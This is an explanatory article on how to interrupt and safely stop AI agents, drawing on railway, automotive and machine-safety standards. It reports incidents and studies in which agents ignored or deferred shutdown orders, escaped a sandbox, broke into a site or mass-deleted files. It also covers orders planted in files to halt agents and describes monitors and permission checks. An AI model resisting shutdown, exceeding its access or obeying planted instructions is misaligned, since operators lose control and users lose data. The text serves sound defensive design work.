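# Interruptibility, Fail-Safe and Fail-Secure Design for AI Systems: Methods, Standards and Law

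## What it means to stop an AI system safely

Interruptibility means that an operator can pause, redirect or stop an AI system at any point without the system preventing it. Fail-safe design aims to ensure that the state a system ends up in after a fault or a stop still protects people from harm, and fail-secure design aims to ensure that this state still keeps intruders out. News reports and bills in Congress often call all of this a "kill switch", a name that suits a machine with one plug but fits most AI systems badly, as an ordinary office job shows.

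Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies 500 records at a time, checks the copies, deletes the originals and moves on to the next batch. It also edits the billing software's settings and emails each customer a new login. During the job it holds an administrator's password, and it has opened a gap in the company's firewall so that the two databases can connect. Around record 20,000, an employee notices that some addresses are being assigned to the wrong customers and wants to stop the agent.

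The employee needs a stop mechanism, such as a button, command or cable, that actually ends the agent's activity. The agent must not prevent its use, whether by disabling the mechanism or by carrying on after a stop order. There must also be a safe state, in which the company's systems can remain without unacceptable harm until someone fixes them. At record 20,000 there may be no such state. Half the customers are in one database and half in the other, one batch may be in both, and the firewall is still open. If the invoices go out at midnight, an instant stop at 11.55 could do more damage than letting the agent finish the batch and restore the settings.

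### What exactly the operator is stopping

The core of the agent is a model, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a computer program that processes inputs to make predictions, classify things or generate content. Most of what a model does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. During training, the developer runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule assigns a number, called a reward, to the result of the model's output or action, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

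Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model outputs a next step, often a request to use a tool, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. An operator who wants to stop an agent therefore has to stop at least the loop and any tool call already under way. Ending the loop does not recall a sent email, and it may not cancel a deletion that the database server has already begun.

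Several parties may be able to stop an AI system. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts into use a system built on that model, and the operator is whoever is entitled to start, redirect and stop that system. In the records case, these could be an AI company, a software firm and the customer's IT department. The IT department can stop this one agent, the software firm can cancel the agent's access to the databases, and the AI company can cut off the model for everybody.

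Those who can stop an agent can pause it, redirect it, shut it down or withdraw its model from service. Pausing holds the agent between steps with its history intact, so that it can resume. Redirecting changes its instructions while it runs, for example by telling it to finish this batch, close the firewall and then report. Shutting down ends the process and loses the agent's record of what it had done, unless the software saved the history. The weights stay on disk, so anyone with access to them can start another agent. Withdrawing a model from service means that its provider stops offering it, which halts the records job and every other job on that model, including those whose operators had no complaint. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that the broader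 the intervention, the more collateral disruption it may cause. Redirecting looks like the best choice for the half-moved records, but it works only if the agent still follows instructions, and the operator has some reason to doubt that when the agent is scrambling addresses.

### Each requirement can fail without the others

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw on her email inbox and had told it to ask before acting. By her account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises, the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long history to fit the model's limits. It then began deleting emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's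 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. She ran to the computer running the agent and killed its processes.

A working stop mechanism did exist, then, at the host machine. The orders from the phone were a different kind of thing: messages to the agent, which had an effect only if the agent acted on them. The inbox had no safe state either, if the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), is right that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. (The AI Incident Database is more cautious and writes that it attempted to.)

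The stop mechanism itself can fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to prevent such access. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timings from the company's report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent's willingness to stop makes no difference if the stop command never reaches it. If the automatic stop failed in the same way on the records job, the database would keep getting worse even if the agent was willing to stop.

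A system can also have a safe state without a reliable switch or an obedient agent. If the records agent works on a duplicate of the database and has no access to the live one, the switch can fail and the agent can ignore every order, and the company loses only some computing time. Researchers rely on this when they test agents. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown orders into recorded agent sessions. For their two benchmark sets of programming and command-line tasks, they executed none of the commands the models returned, so a model that ignored the order could not damage anything.

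Their results also show that a failure to stop can look ordinary. They tested seven current models and gave each a tool for checking that the order really came from the operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark and 3.6% on the other, but no model complied in every scenario. In one test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine and then deferred it, on the ground that its fix was finished but not yet submitted. The stated reason was unsubmitted work rather than self-preservation, but an operator who needed the system stopped by midnight would have the same problem in both cases.

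An agent can also be too easy to stop. In runs without the checking tool, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown orders where an outsider might plant them, in files and query results that the agents read as part of their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 such orders. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped on only one, but without the checking tool it also failed to comply with 23% of the direct stop orders on the command-line tasks. An intruder who can halt the job at the worst moment threatens the company with the half-moved records as much as an agent that will not halt. A stop mechanism therefore has to work for the operator and no one else.

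### From railway signals to AI kill switches

Engineers were working on safe states long before anyone had to worry about how a machine would respond to its off switch. On 21 January 1876, during a blizzard at Abbots Ripton in England, signals froze in the "clear" position. An express hit a coal train, a second express ran into the wreckage, and thirteen people died. *Fail-safe Systems*, an IEEE overview, traces fail-safe design to the electromechanical railway signals of the late nineteenth century, in which a broken wire or a failed relay (a switch held in position by an electric current) made the signal show "stop". If green needs current and red does not, a cut wire or a flat battery turns the signal red without anyone doing anything. However, a stray wire that touches the circuit can supply current and hold the signal at green, which railway engineers call a wrong-side failure.

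Factories have emergency stops, and refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said that in a factory the kill switch is "one big switch", but that for AI it is more of an aspiration (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

Unlike a lathe, an AI system that learns might change its behaviour because it has been stopped before. Formal work on this problem began in 2015 and 2016. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Soares and colleagues (2015) used the word "corrigible" for agents that let people switch them off, and showed one way to make an agent indifferent to the switch. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford followed in 2016 with safe interruptibility, the property that interruptions during training do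 not teach an agent to avoid or seek them. Newspapers called this Google's "big red button". In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called that description misleading. They wrote that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge" and that the difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

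Political demand for an AI kill switch came in 2026. In July a number of OpenAI's models evaded their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two members of Congress responded with an AI Kill Switch Act, as Stan reports. In September California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, while the UK government rejected calls for one, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. By then, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

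### Why AI makes an old problem harder

Unlike a railway signal, which has no representation of the wire that controls it, an AI system may represent its own shutdown. It can learn to do so in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, explains that if shutdown means a score of zero from then on and continuing would earn more than zero, the agent scores higher by preventing the shutdown. If continuing would earn less than zero, it scores higher by causing the shutdown. This can happen without anyone designing the agent to preserve itself. A system can also learn about its shutdown from text it reads. In an experiment that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses, researchers gave the model Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Philosophers and experimenters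 disagree about how much such tests reveal, but a stop mechanism for a system that can read its operator's email has to allow for the possibility that the system has information about it.

A system is harder to stop when it runs in many places. El Mhamdi and colleagues' remark about kill switches applies well to one agent on one computer. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall much the same about a local cut-off: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing it on a global scale almost impossible. Stan reports that large models run across data centres in many countries, that companies build these so that no single failure takes the service down, and that the developer may not control all of them. The redundancy that keeps a model available through a power cut also makes it harder to shut down deliberately. Where a developer has published a model's weights,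 people can run their own copies, which can keep running after the developer withdraws the model from service. Even the records job may involve several agents, since an agent can start others to handle parts of its task.

The effects of an agent's actions also remain after it stops. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, which is its context and accumulated information, from the world state, which is the changes it has made outside itself. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the agent's history. Rolling back the world state depends on which actions produced it, and some actions have no remedy or only an impractical one. Databases have long handled half-finished work with transactions, which either complete or leave no changes. But *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a transaction writes to a single storage engine that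 can undo its own changes, whereas one agent task may change files, a database, configuration settings and a web service. The paper proposes logging every change under the task's identifier, so that software can abort the task by restoring a snapshot where the system keeps versions and running a compensating action where it does not. If several agents write to the same place, the abort must also preserve the other agents' work.

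For the company's records, this would mean restoring the deleted originals from a snapshot, putting the old billing settings back and closing the firewall. The emails can't be unsent, so the best available compensation is a second email. Few systems seem to offer even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, and even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments. The survey counted research papers, so commercial products may do better.

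The faster an agent acts, the more there is to clean up after it is stopped. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted a developer's files at that rate, or about 466 a second. A person who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost about 4,700 more files. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do.

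All of this assumes that somebody knows there is something to stop. A broken signal wire is easy to detect because the current stops. Similarly, a watchdog timer forces a computer to restart if a program stops responding for too long. But an AI agent that has gone wrong usually keeps responding. Yue's agent kept working through the inbox after it had lost a safety instruction. In Biyani and colleagues' runs without the checking tool, 385 of the 502 responses that failed to comply neither stopped nor registered a refusal or a delay; most continued the task. A watchdog timer would not catch the agent that attaches addresses to the wrong customers, because the agent finishes each batch on schedule. The company finds out only because an employee happens to look at the addresses.

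## Fail-safe and fail-secure: what each protects when something breaks

Building designers decide in advance what each door will do in a power cut. A lock that needs power to stay locked will open, so nobody is trapped. Le Guernic (2014), in *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis*, calls this lock fail-safe with regard to power failure. A lock that needs power to open will stay locked, which keeps people from reaching what is behind it, and Le Guernic calls it fail-secure.

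The general definitions follow the same pattern. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make some part of a system fail. A system is fail-safe if its safety requirements still hold when faults occur, and fail-secure if its security requirements still hold. Safety requirements keep the system from harming itself or the people and things around it. Security requirements mainly protect sensitive data from people who would misuse it. (Engineers also call a system fault-tolerant if it keeps doing its ordinary job despite faults and gets worse only gradually as they add up.)

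One building can be both fail-safe and fail-secure. Le Guernic imagines an office where employees must always be able to escape and nobody may remove the secret documents kept in the safes. If the office doors unlock in a power cut and the safes stay locked, the building meets both requirements. Staff must also lock secret files away, because a file left on a desk is unprotected once the office doors unlock.

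### The failures have to be on the list

The words "with regard to power failure" matter because the same lock may behave differently in a fire or after a software error. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard under which independent organisations certify the security of computer products, also requires the types of failure to be specified. Under its requirement FPT_FLS.1, a product's security functions "shall preserve a secure state when the following types of failures occur", and whoever specifies the product must list those failures, such as a power loss or a memory error.

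In a secure state, the data the security functions rely on are consistent, and those functions still enforce the product's security requirements correctly. The list of failures can include "hard" ones, which may need a repair, and "soft" ones, which may need only a reset. A buyer learns nothing from the certificate about unlisted failures. Le Guernic also notes that vendors don't have to claim FPT_FLS.1.

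Another requirement in the standard, FPT_RCV.4, fits the case of the half-moved customer records. It requires a function to either finish or return to a consistent and secure state after any of the failures it lists. An agent that halts with one batch in both databases and the firewall open has done neither. The standard also has requirements for products that keep some or all of their capabilities running through a failure. These requirements depend on FPT_FLS.1, so a vendor who claims that a product keeps working must normally also claim that it stays secure.

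According to Le Guernic, when NATO certifies security equipment, the analyst counts how many failures would have to occur before secret data might leak, rather than naming the failures. The number required depends on how secret the data are. Le Guernic's example is an encryption device that must never output its key or the original message. Two encryptors each encrypt the message with the same key, and a comparator outputs the result only if the two agree. If one encryptor breaks and emits the raw key, the results differ and the comparator outputs nothing. If only the comparator breaks, it can pass on only encrypted text. But if an encryptor emits the key while the comparator is also broken, the key can get out, so the device is fail-secure against only one fault.

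Le Guernic's definitions of fail-safe and fail-secure cover faults but not active attacks. The Common Criteria likewise put resistance to physical tampering in a separate requirement.

### Degraded, operational and silent

A system can do several things after a fault besides stop. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) classifies the possibilities for cars. It gives a specific combination of faults, f, a value o(f), which is 1 if the system is in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk) and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 otherwise. If the function continues, the taxonomy also compares its performance with the nominal performance, the level a fault-free system should reach.

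| Term | o(f) | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Nominal or better | One of two steering motors fails, and the other is strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal | An engine's "limp home" mode lets the driver continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | 0 | None | An automated car pulls over and stops |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Not considered | Both steering motors fail at speed |

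After the same fault, a component and the system that contains it can have different labels. In Stolte and colleagues' steering example, a faulty motor is fail-safe because it stops turning the wheels but doesn't resist the other motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the nominal force, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely. A label for an entire system is hard to justify because a single combination of faults that the designers didn't cover would invalidate it.

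Fail-silent means that a component produces no output after it fails. This stops wrong results from spreading to other components, but silence is not always safe. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) uses the example of a car's headlamps, where one hazard is that the lights go out during night driving. Headlamps that respond to a fault by switching off are fail-silent, but they cause this hazard.

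### One word for opposite designs

Published definitions disagree, sometimes completely. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives "fail-safe" two meanings. The first is a synonym for fail-secure. The second is a way of shutting functions down that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, even if the failure compromises security. Shirey calls the two meanings "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of Internet documents not to use the term without defining it. NIST, the US standards agency, has kept only the second meaning in its glossary. Under its definitions, a failure may still compromise security in a *fail safe* system and may still cause damage in a *fail secure* one.

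The car literature also uses these terms inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues found that some publications expect a fail-operational system to keep working fully, while others expect it to keep only a core function until it reaches a defined state. Outside the car industry, they found that Möller and Hansson use "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail, and "safe fail" for what most engineers call fail-safe. Dantas and Nigam rank fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational in order of increasing strictness. Stolte and colleagues drop fail-silent, partly because other authors don't separate it clearly from fail-safe.

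For AI agents, the most important disagreement may be over what counts as harm. The car safety standard ISO 26262 counts only physical injury and damage to people's health, so an agent that deletes 20,000 customer records has probably harmed nobody by that standard. The same agent has failed unsafely under NIST's definition if the company listed those records among the things to protect. NIST's definition is more useful for software agents because the damage they do is mostly to data.

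### What "closed" does to a valve, a door and a permission check

Fail-open and fail-closed describe only the position something ends up in when it fails. Whether that position protects anyone depends on what it blocks.

If a spring shuts a gas valve when the power fails, the valve fails closed and the gas stops, which is usually what everyone wants. Put the same spring on a valve that supplies cooling water, and the machine overheats. With a door, "closed" doesn't even settle whether people can get through. Magnets hold many fire doors open, and in a power cut the doors swing shut to keep out smoke, but anyone can still push through them. A vault door that fails closed stays locked. (To an electrician, a closed switch is one that lets current through.)

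In software, a permission check fails closed if the system refuses any request that it can't check. This is the usual security advice, and it works well for a request to delete a database, but it can also block an order to stop. Suppose the employee who notices the scrambled addresses presses the stop button, which has to confirm the employee's identity, while the login service is down. If the check fails closed, the system refuses the order and the agent keeps working. If it fails open, anyone who can take down the login service can halt the job. It is clearer to write down what happens to each kind of request, for example "refuse new deletions, but accept a stop from the machine's own console".

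### When one default has to serve both purposes

Le Guernic's building avoids a conflict because the people and the documents are behind different doors, whereas a cockpit has one door for both purposes. In an exercise from AI Safety Book's *Safe Design Principles*, the cockpit door stays locked by default so that nobody can enter without the pilot's permission. If the pilot passes out, the lock also keeps out the crew who could help, so they know a code that lets them in if the pilot doesn't reply within a set time. The wait gives a conscious pilot time to respond, but it delays help if the pilot has passed out.

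Dantas and Nigam describe how security measures can interfere with safety, and vice versa. A firewall protects a car's internal network from intruders, but if it sits on a channel that carries safety messages, it may block one by mistake. Intruders can also target the safety mechanisms themselves. If a machine shuts down at the first sign of a fault, someone who can fake that sign can shut it down. In their tests, Biyani and colleagues exploited a model's willingness to stop in much the same way, by planting shutdown orders.

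### Three AI systems with a broken part

Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for running AI models, passes prompts and outputs through a filter that looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and a separate field contains an error message that the filter didn't run. The filter therefore fails open unless the customer's own software checks that field and withholds the text. The filter mainly protects the reader, both from harmful text that the model produces unprompted and from users who coax the model into producing it. An occasional unfiltered answer is probably acceptable if it keeps an invoice-summarising tool online, but probably not in a chatbot that talks to teenagers about their problems.

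An agent that loses contact with its monitor is a harder case, because the agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that in this mode a classifier reviews each tool call for potentially destructive actions before it runs. Anthropic made the mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, by the blogger finisky, says that if the classifier times out or returns an unreadable answer, the software blocks the action and asks the user instead. This protects the developer's files from the agent's mistakes and from any outsider who has planted instructions for the agent to find. However, finisky points out that an unreliable classifier would keep interrupting the user.

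Blocking every action can also leave a system in an unsafe state. Suppose the records agent loses its monitor while the firewall is open, and the software refuses all further tool calls. This protects the customer records from the agent, but it also blocks the call that would have closed the firewall, so the company's network stays open to intruders. The agent has failed closed without being fail-secure. The company could avoid this by approving a few clean-up actions in advance, or by giving the job of closing the firewall to a separate program that doesn't need the monitor.

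Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and the server running the model fails. The hospital needs to protect the patient from a fault rather than from a person. If the warning box stays empty, a doctor may assume the drugs are safe together. Stolte and colleagues make a similar point about cars, noting that when a system normally runs all the time, its sudden silence also conveys information. Electronic stability control usually alerts the driver when it has shut down. The assistant should likewise show that it is unavailable, so that doctors go back to checking by hand.

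The patient's medical records need a different default. They should stay locked to unauthorized people during the outage, while authorized doctors can still open them. The hospital can do both, much as Le Guernic's building does, as long as access to the records doesn't depend on the failed server.

### What a timed-out permission check costs

Sometimes a company can choose between failing open and failing closed by comparing their costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's AI agent receives 100,000 requests and a permission check, which must approve each one, times out on 100 of them. One of those 100 is harmful and would cost the company $50,000 if it went through. The other 99 are legitimate, and refusing each one would cost $200 in lost work.

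If the check fails open, all 100 requests go through and the company loses $50,000. If it fails closed, the company refuses 99 legitimate requests and loses $200 on each, or $19,800 in total. Failing closed is cheaper as long as refusing a legitimate request costs less than about $505 ($50,000 divided by 99).

More generally, let p be the share of timed-out requests that are harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful one through, and c the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(H + c). With H at $50,000 and c at $200, the threshold is about 0.4%, or one harmful request in 251. If the timeouts are random, they hit harmful and harmless requests alike, and the company can estimate p from its ordinary traffic. (Timeouts may not be quite random even without an attacker. Long, complicated requests could time out more often, and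 they might also be more dangerous.)

Suppose an attacker has learned how to make the check time out, perhaps by sending requests that take too long to analyse, and all 100 timed-out requests are now harmful. Failing open would cost 100 × $50,000 = $5 million, while failing closed would cost nothing because none of the 100 requests is legitimate. The check still times out on one request in a thousand, so its measured reliability is unchanged. But p has risen from 1% to 100%, and the company can't estimate it from past traffic because the attacker chooses it. The company therefore can't rely on averages, as it could with random faults, and has to work out the most damage the attacker could do.

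Failing closed isn't always the better choice under that calculation. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble could take the permission check offline for everyone. If all 100,000 requests were legitimate and the company refused every one, it would lose $20 million. Failing closed turns a possible break-in into a possible outage, and a company that runs an emergency service might consider the outage worse.

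The company could also choose an option in between, such as failing open for requests that can do little damage and sending the others to a person. It could also cap the number of unchecked requests. If the software let through only the first ten timed-out requests and refused the rest, the attacker with 100 harmful requests could do at most $500,000 of damage.

### When nothing has broken

All these designs respond to a detected fault. In IEEE's overview, the defining principle of fail-safe systems is that the failure itself triggers the protection. But the agent that scrambles addresses triggers no protection, because every component is working.

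Stolte and colleagues' scheme does not cover this case. They assume that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state, and they call such a system operational. They acknowledge that their definitions presume the designers have specified the system sufficiently and fully considered its technological limitations. For hazards that come from a poor specification or an unconsidered limitation, rather than from an internal fault, they point to a separate car standard, ISO 21448.

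Ordinary software can also do the wrong thing with every component working, which programmers call a bug. But a programmer can usually find the lines of code that caused the bug and compare them with what the program was supposed to do. Nobody has written a complete specification of how an agent should move customer records, and no line in the model's weights assigns the addresses. The gap between what the designers specified and what they wanted is likely to be much wider for a learned system, and most of its dangerous behaviour may well fall into that gap.

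Engineers can recover some of the old protection by turning a wrong action into a fault that software can detect. Dantas and Nigam note that monitors often use plausibility checks, which test whether a result makes sense. In the records job, a small program could compare each copied address with the original before the agent deletes the original, and halt the job at the first mismatch. This works because the old database still holds the correct addresses. Such a check would be much harder to write for an agent that drafts contracts or chooses which patients to call first.

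Running a second model and comparing the answers may help less than it seems to. Le Guernic's comparator catches a broken encryptor because the other encryptor still works. Two copies of the same model may well scramble an address in the same way, and the comparator would then miss the error. Dantas and Nigam distinguish backups that share an implementation from those that don't, and warn that designers have to understand how independent the backups are. Two models from different companies would probably be a better pair, but they may still make some of the same mistakes if both learned from much of the same text.

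## Safe states: what an AI system should stop into

Halting the records job at the first wrong address prevents more mistakes but leaves the job half done. Whether the company can leave it like that overnight depends on what counts as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one without unreasonable risk, which allows some risk up to a threshold. They argue that judging a stop also means considering neighbouring systems. If an automated car pulls over after a fault, for example, other drivers may have to adapt.

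They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who locates the safe state in the object that a computer controls, not in the computer. This distinction matters for AI agents because a stopped agent is in the same condition whether it was working on a company's live database or on a duplicate, while the effect on the company is different.

Switching an AI system off often doesn't leave it in a safe state. A car that switches itself off in the fast lane becomes an obstacle. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system overnight to move suspected strokes to the top of the queue of brain scans. If the system shuts down without warning, a stroke patient may wait behind forty routine scans. A safe state there might be a queue in order of arrival, plus a radiologist who knows that the scans haven't been sorted by urgency. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so its essential controls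 have to be fail-operational. The EU's AI Act calls for a way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but someone still has to work out what that state is for each system.

Safe states can also expire. Half-moved customer records may do no harm at 6 p.m. and produce thousands of wrong invoices at midnight.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for where and how a vehicle stops when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A Level 3 system drives but may need a person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

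The right condition depends on the vehicle, the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and turn on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar (a laser sensor) is damaged might halt where it is.

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out a problem with J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition, which can vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. If the term means whatever stop the system can still make, every system that stops achieves it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then count as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The essay proposes two terms instead. The attainable condition is the best the car can do with whatever still works.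 The expected condition is the best a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both achievable and expected. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check for a clear path, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, even though it is still expected to reach the shoulder. The essay counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

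Even the expected condition might not be safe. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of the car standard ISO 21448 equates the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. They agree with the distinction, because a car in a minimal risk condition may still pose more than the acceptable risk. The name may add to the confusion. A May 2026 proposal for UN rules on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

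The distinction between attainable and expected also works well for software agents. Suppose the records agent receives a stop order, finishes its batch, and then can't close the firewall because its password has expired. It has reached the attainable condition, but the company should record a failure, since a properly designed system would have closed the firewall. If stopping tests required only the attainable condition, a badly designed agent would pass all of them.

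### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders also distinguish between ways of stopping. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three defined in that electrical safety standard. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while bringing the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards.

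A machine may need power to stop well, so cutting the power immediately isn't always the most cautious choice. According to ABB's *Product manual*, the IRC5 robot controller performs a category 1 stop by braking with the robot's motors and removing power after about one second. Losing power can also create a hazard. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot's arm drop on a worker.

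Category 2 has the opposite weakness, because the machine still has power and can move again. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, states that Category 2 may not be used to shut down a machine in case of danger. Schneider Electric explains that the builder's risk assessment determines which of the three categories a machine needs.

The standard covers machinery, so applying it to software is only an analogy, but a useful one:

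| Category | Machine | Records agent | Main weakness for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Software kills the agent's processes and revokes its passwords | Leaves a partial batch and an open firewall |
| 1 | Machine stops under control, then power goes off | Software refuses new batches, settles the current one, closes the firewall, then kills the processes and revokes the passwords | Allows more time for harm |
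| 2 | Machine stops under control and keeps its power | Software holds the agent before its next step, with its history and passwords intact | Agent can resume, and an intruder could use its access |

The analogy is weakest for category 1. A robot's motors brake it reliably because they have no part in deciding what the robot does, whereas an agent that cleans up after itself uses the same model that was scrambling the addresses. The company would do better to give the clean-up to a small conventional program and set a deadline after which a category 0 stop follows, even if the clean-up is unfinished. If a batch normally takes 20 seconds, a minute is probably enough.

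An operator who suspects that an intruder controls the agent might skip the controlled stop. The half-moved batch is then the lesser problem.

### From leaving the operating range to a confirmed stop

An operator can't always be there to choose a safe state, so a system may have to reach one by itself. Its designers first have to state the conditions in which it may work. For automated cars, these conditions are called the operational design domain and can include types of road, speeds and weather. Connected Automated Driving's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, lists two triggers for fallback: leaving this domain, and a system failure that affects the driving.

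The records agent's operating range could cover two named databases and records with the expected fields, with no more than 500 deletions a minute and no work within an hour of the invoice run. Ordinary code can check all of these limits. The checks should run outside the agent, because an agent that has lost an instruction, as Yue's did, can't be relied on to notice.

It also helps if the check works on a different principle from the thing it checks. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives the example of a device whose cameras don't recognise glass as an obstacle. A pressure sensor can still stop the device when it meets resistance.

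Some failures cut off the system that is supposed to report them, so designers also need a rule for what happens when no signal arrives. A heartbeat is a short signal, sent at regular intervals, that resets a watchdog timer. If the timer runs out, it triggers a stop. Usually the working program sends the heartbeat, which shows only that the program is still running. For an agent, it is better for the monitor to send the heartbeat, and only after its latest checks have passed. If the heartbeats cease, whether because the monitor crashed, a cable was cut or a check failed, the gateway that carries the agent's tool calls blocks them, and no stop command has to get through.

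Designers have to decide how many missed heartbeats a watchdog should tolerate before it stops the agent. Suppose the monitor sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A watchdog that stops the agent after a single miss would cause 864 needless stops a day. If it waits for three misses in a row, the chance of a needless stop at any given second is 0.01³, or one in a million, which is about one every 12 days. If the network loses each heartbeat with probability *q*, waiting for *k* misses in a row cuts this chance to *q*ᵏ. Real networks tend to lose signals in clusters, so the true chance is usually higher than *q*ᵏ. Waiting also delays a real stop by about *k* intervals, and even three seconds can be too long for a fast agent.

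For each transition into a fail-safe state, Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to specify the trigger, the maximum response time, the state to reach, how reliably the system reaches it, and the most damage that is acceptable on the way. The last item is easy to forget, and specifying it requires designers to acknowledge that stopping can itself cause damage. The system need not always stop. In their example, an autonomous car that briefly can't locate an object may carry on if the last known distance was large for its speed, and should otherwise brake.

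Finally, a check has to confirm that the system is in the intended state. A reply of "stopped" from the agent and a log entry that a stop command went out are both weak evidence. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic stop didn't work and the training run continued for hours. For the records job, a separate program could check that no agent process is running, that the databases have received no new writes, that the old passwords no longer work and that the firewall rejects a test connection.

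The system must also stay stopped. Where the need for protection is high, Poretschkin and colleagues require a stop function that overrides all others and remains active until someone resets it with explicit confirmation. Many servers automatically restart any program that stops, so without a lasting stop, the company's own infrastructure might restart the agent a few seconds after the employee shut it down.

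### Missed alarms and needless stops

Deletion limits and database names are easy to check, but detecting an input unlike anything the system can handle is much harder. Any detector needs a threshold, and setting it to miss fewer of these inputs also causes more needless stops.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 10,000 steps, 10 of which involve inputs outside its operating range. On a sensitive setting, the detector catches nine of the 10 but also flags 1% of the 9,990 ordinary steps, causing about 100 needless stops. On a less sensitive setting, it catches six and flags 0.1% of the ordinary steps, causing about 10 needless stops. If a missed alarm does harm *M* and a needless stop does harm *S*, the total harm is *M* + 100*S* on the first setting and 4*M* + 10*S* on the second. The first setting does less harm only if a missed alarm is more than 30 times as harmful as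 a needless stop.

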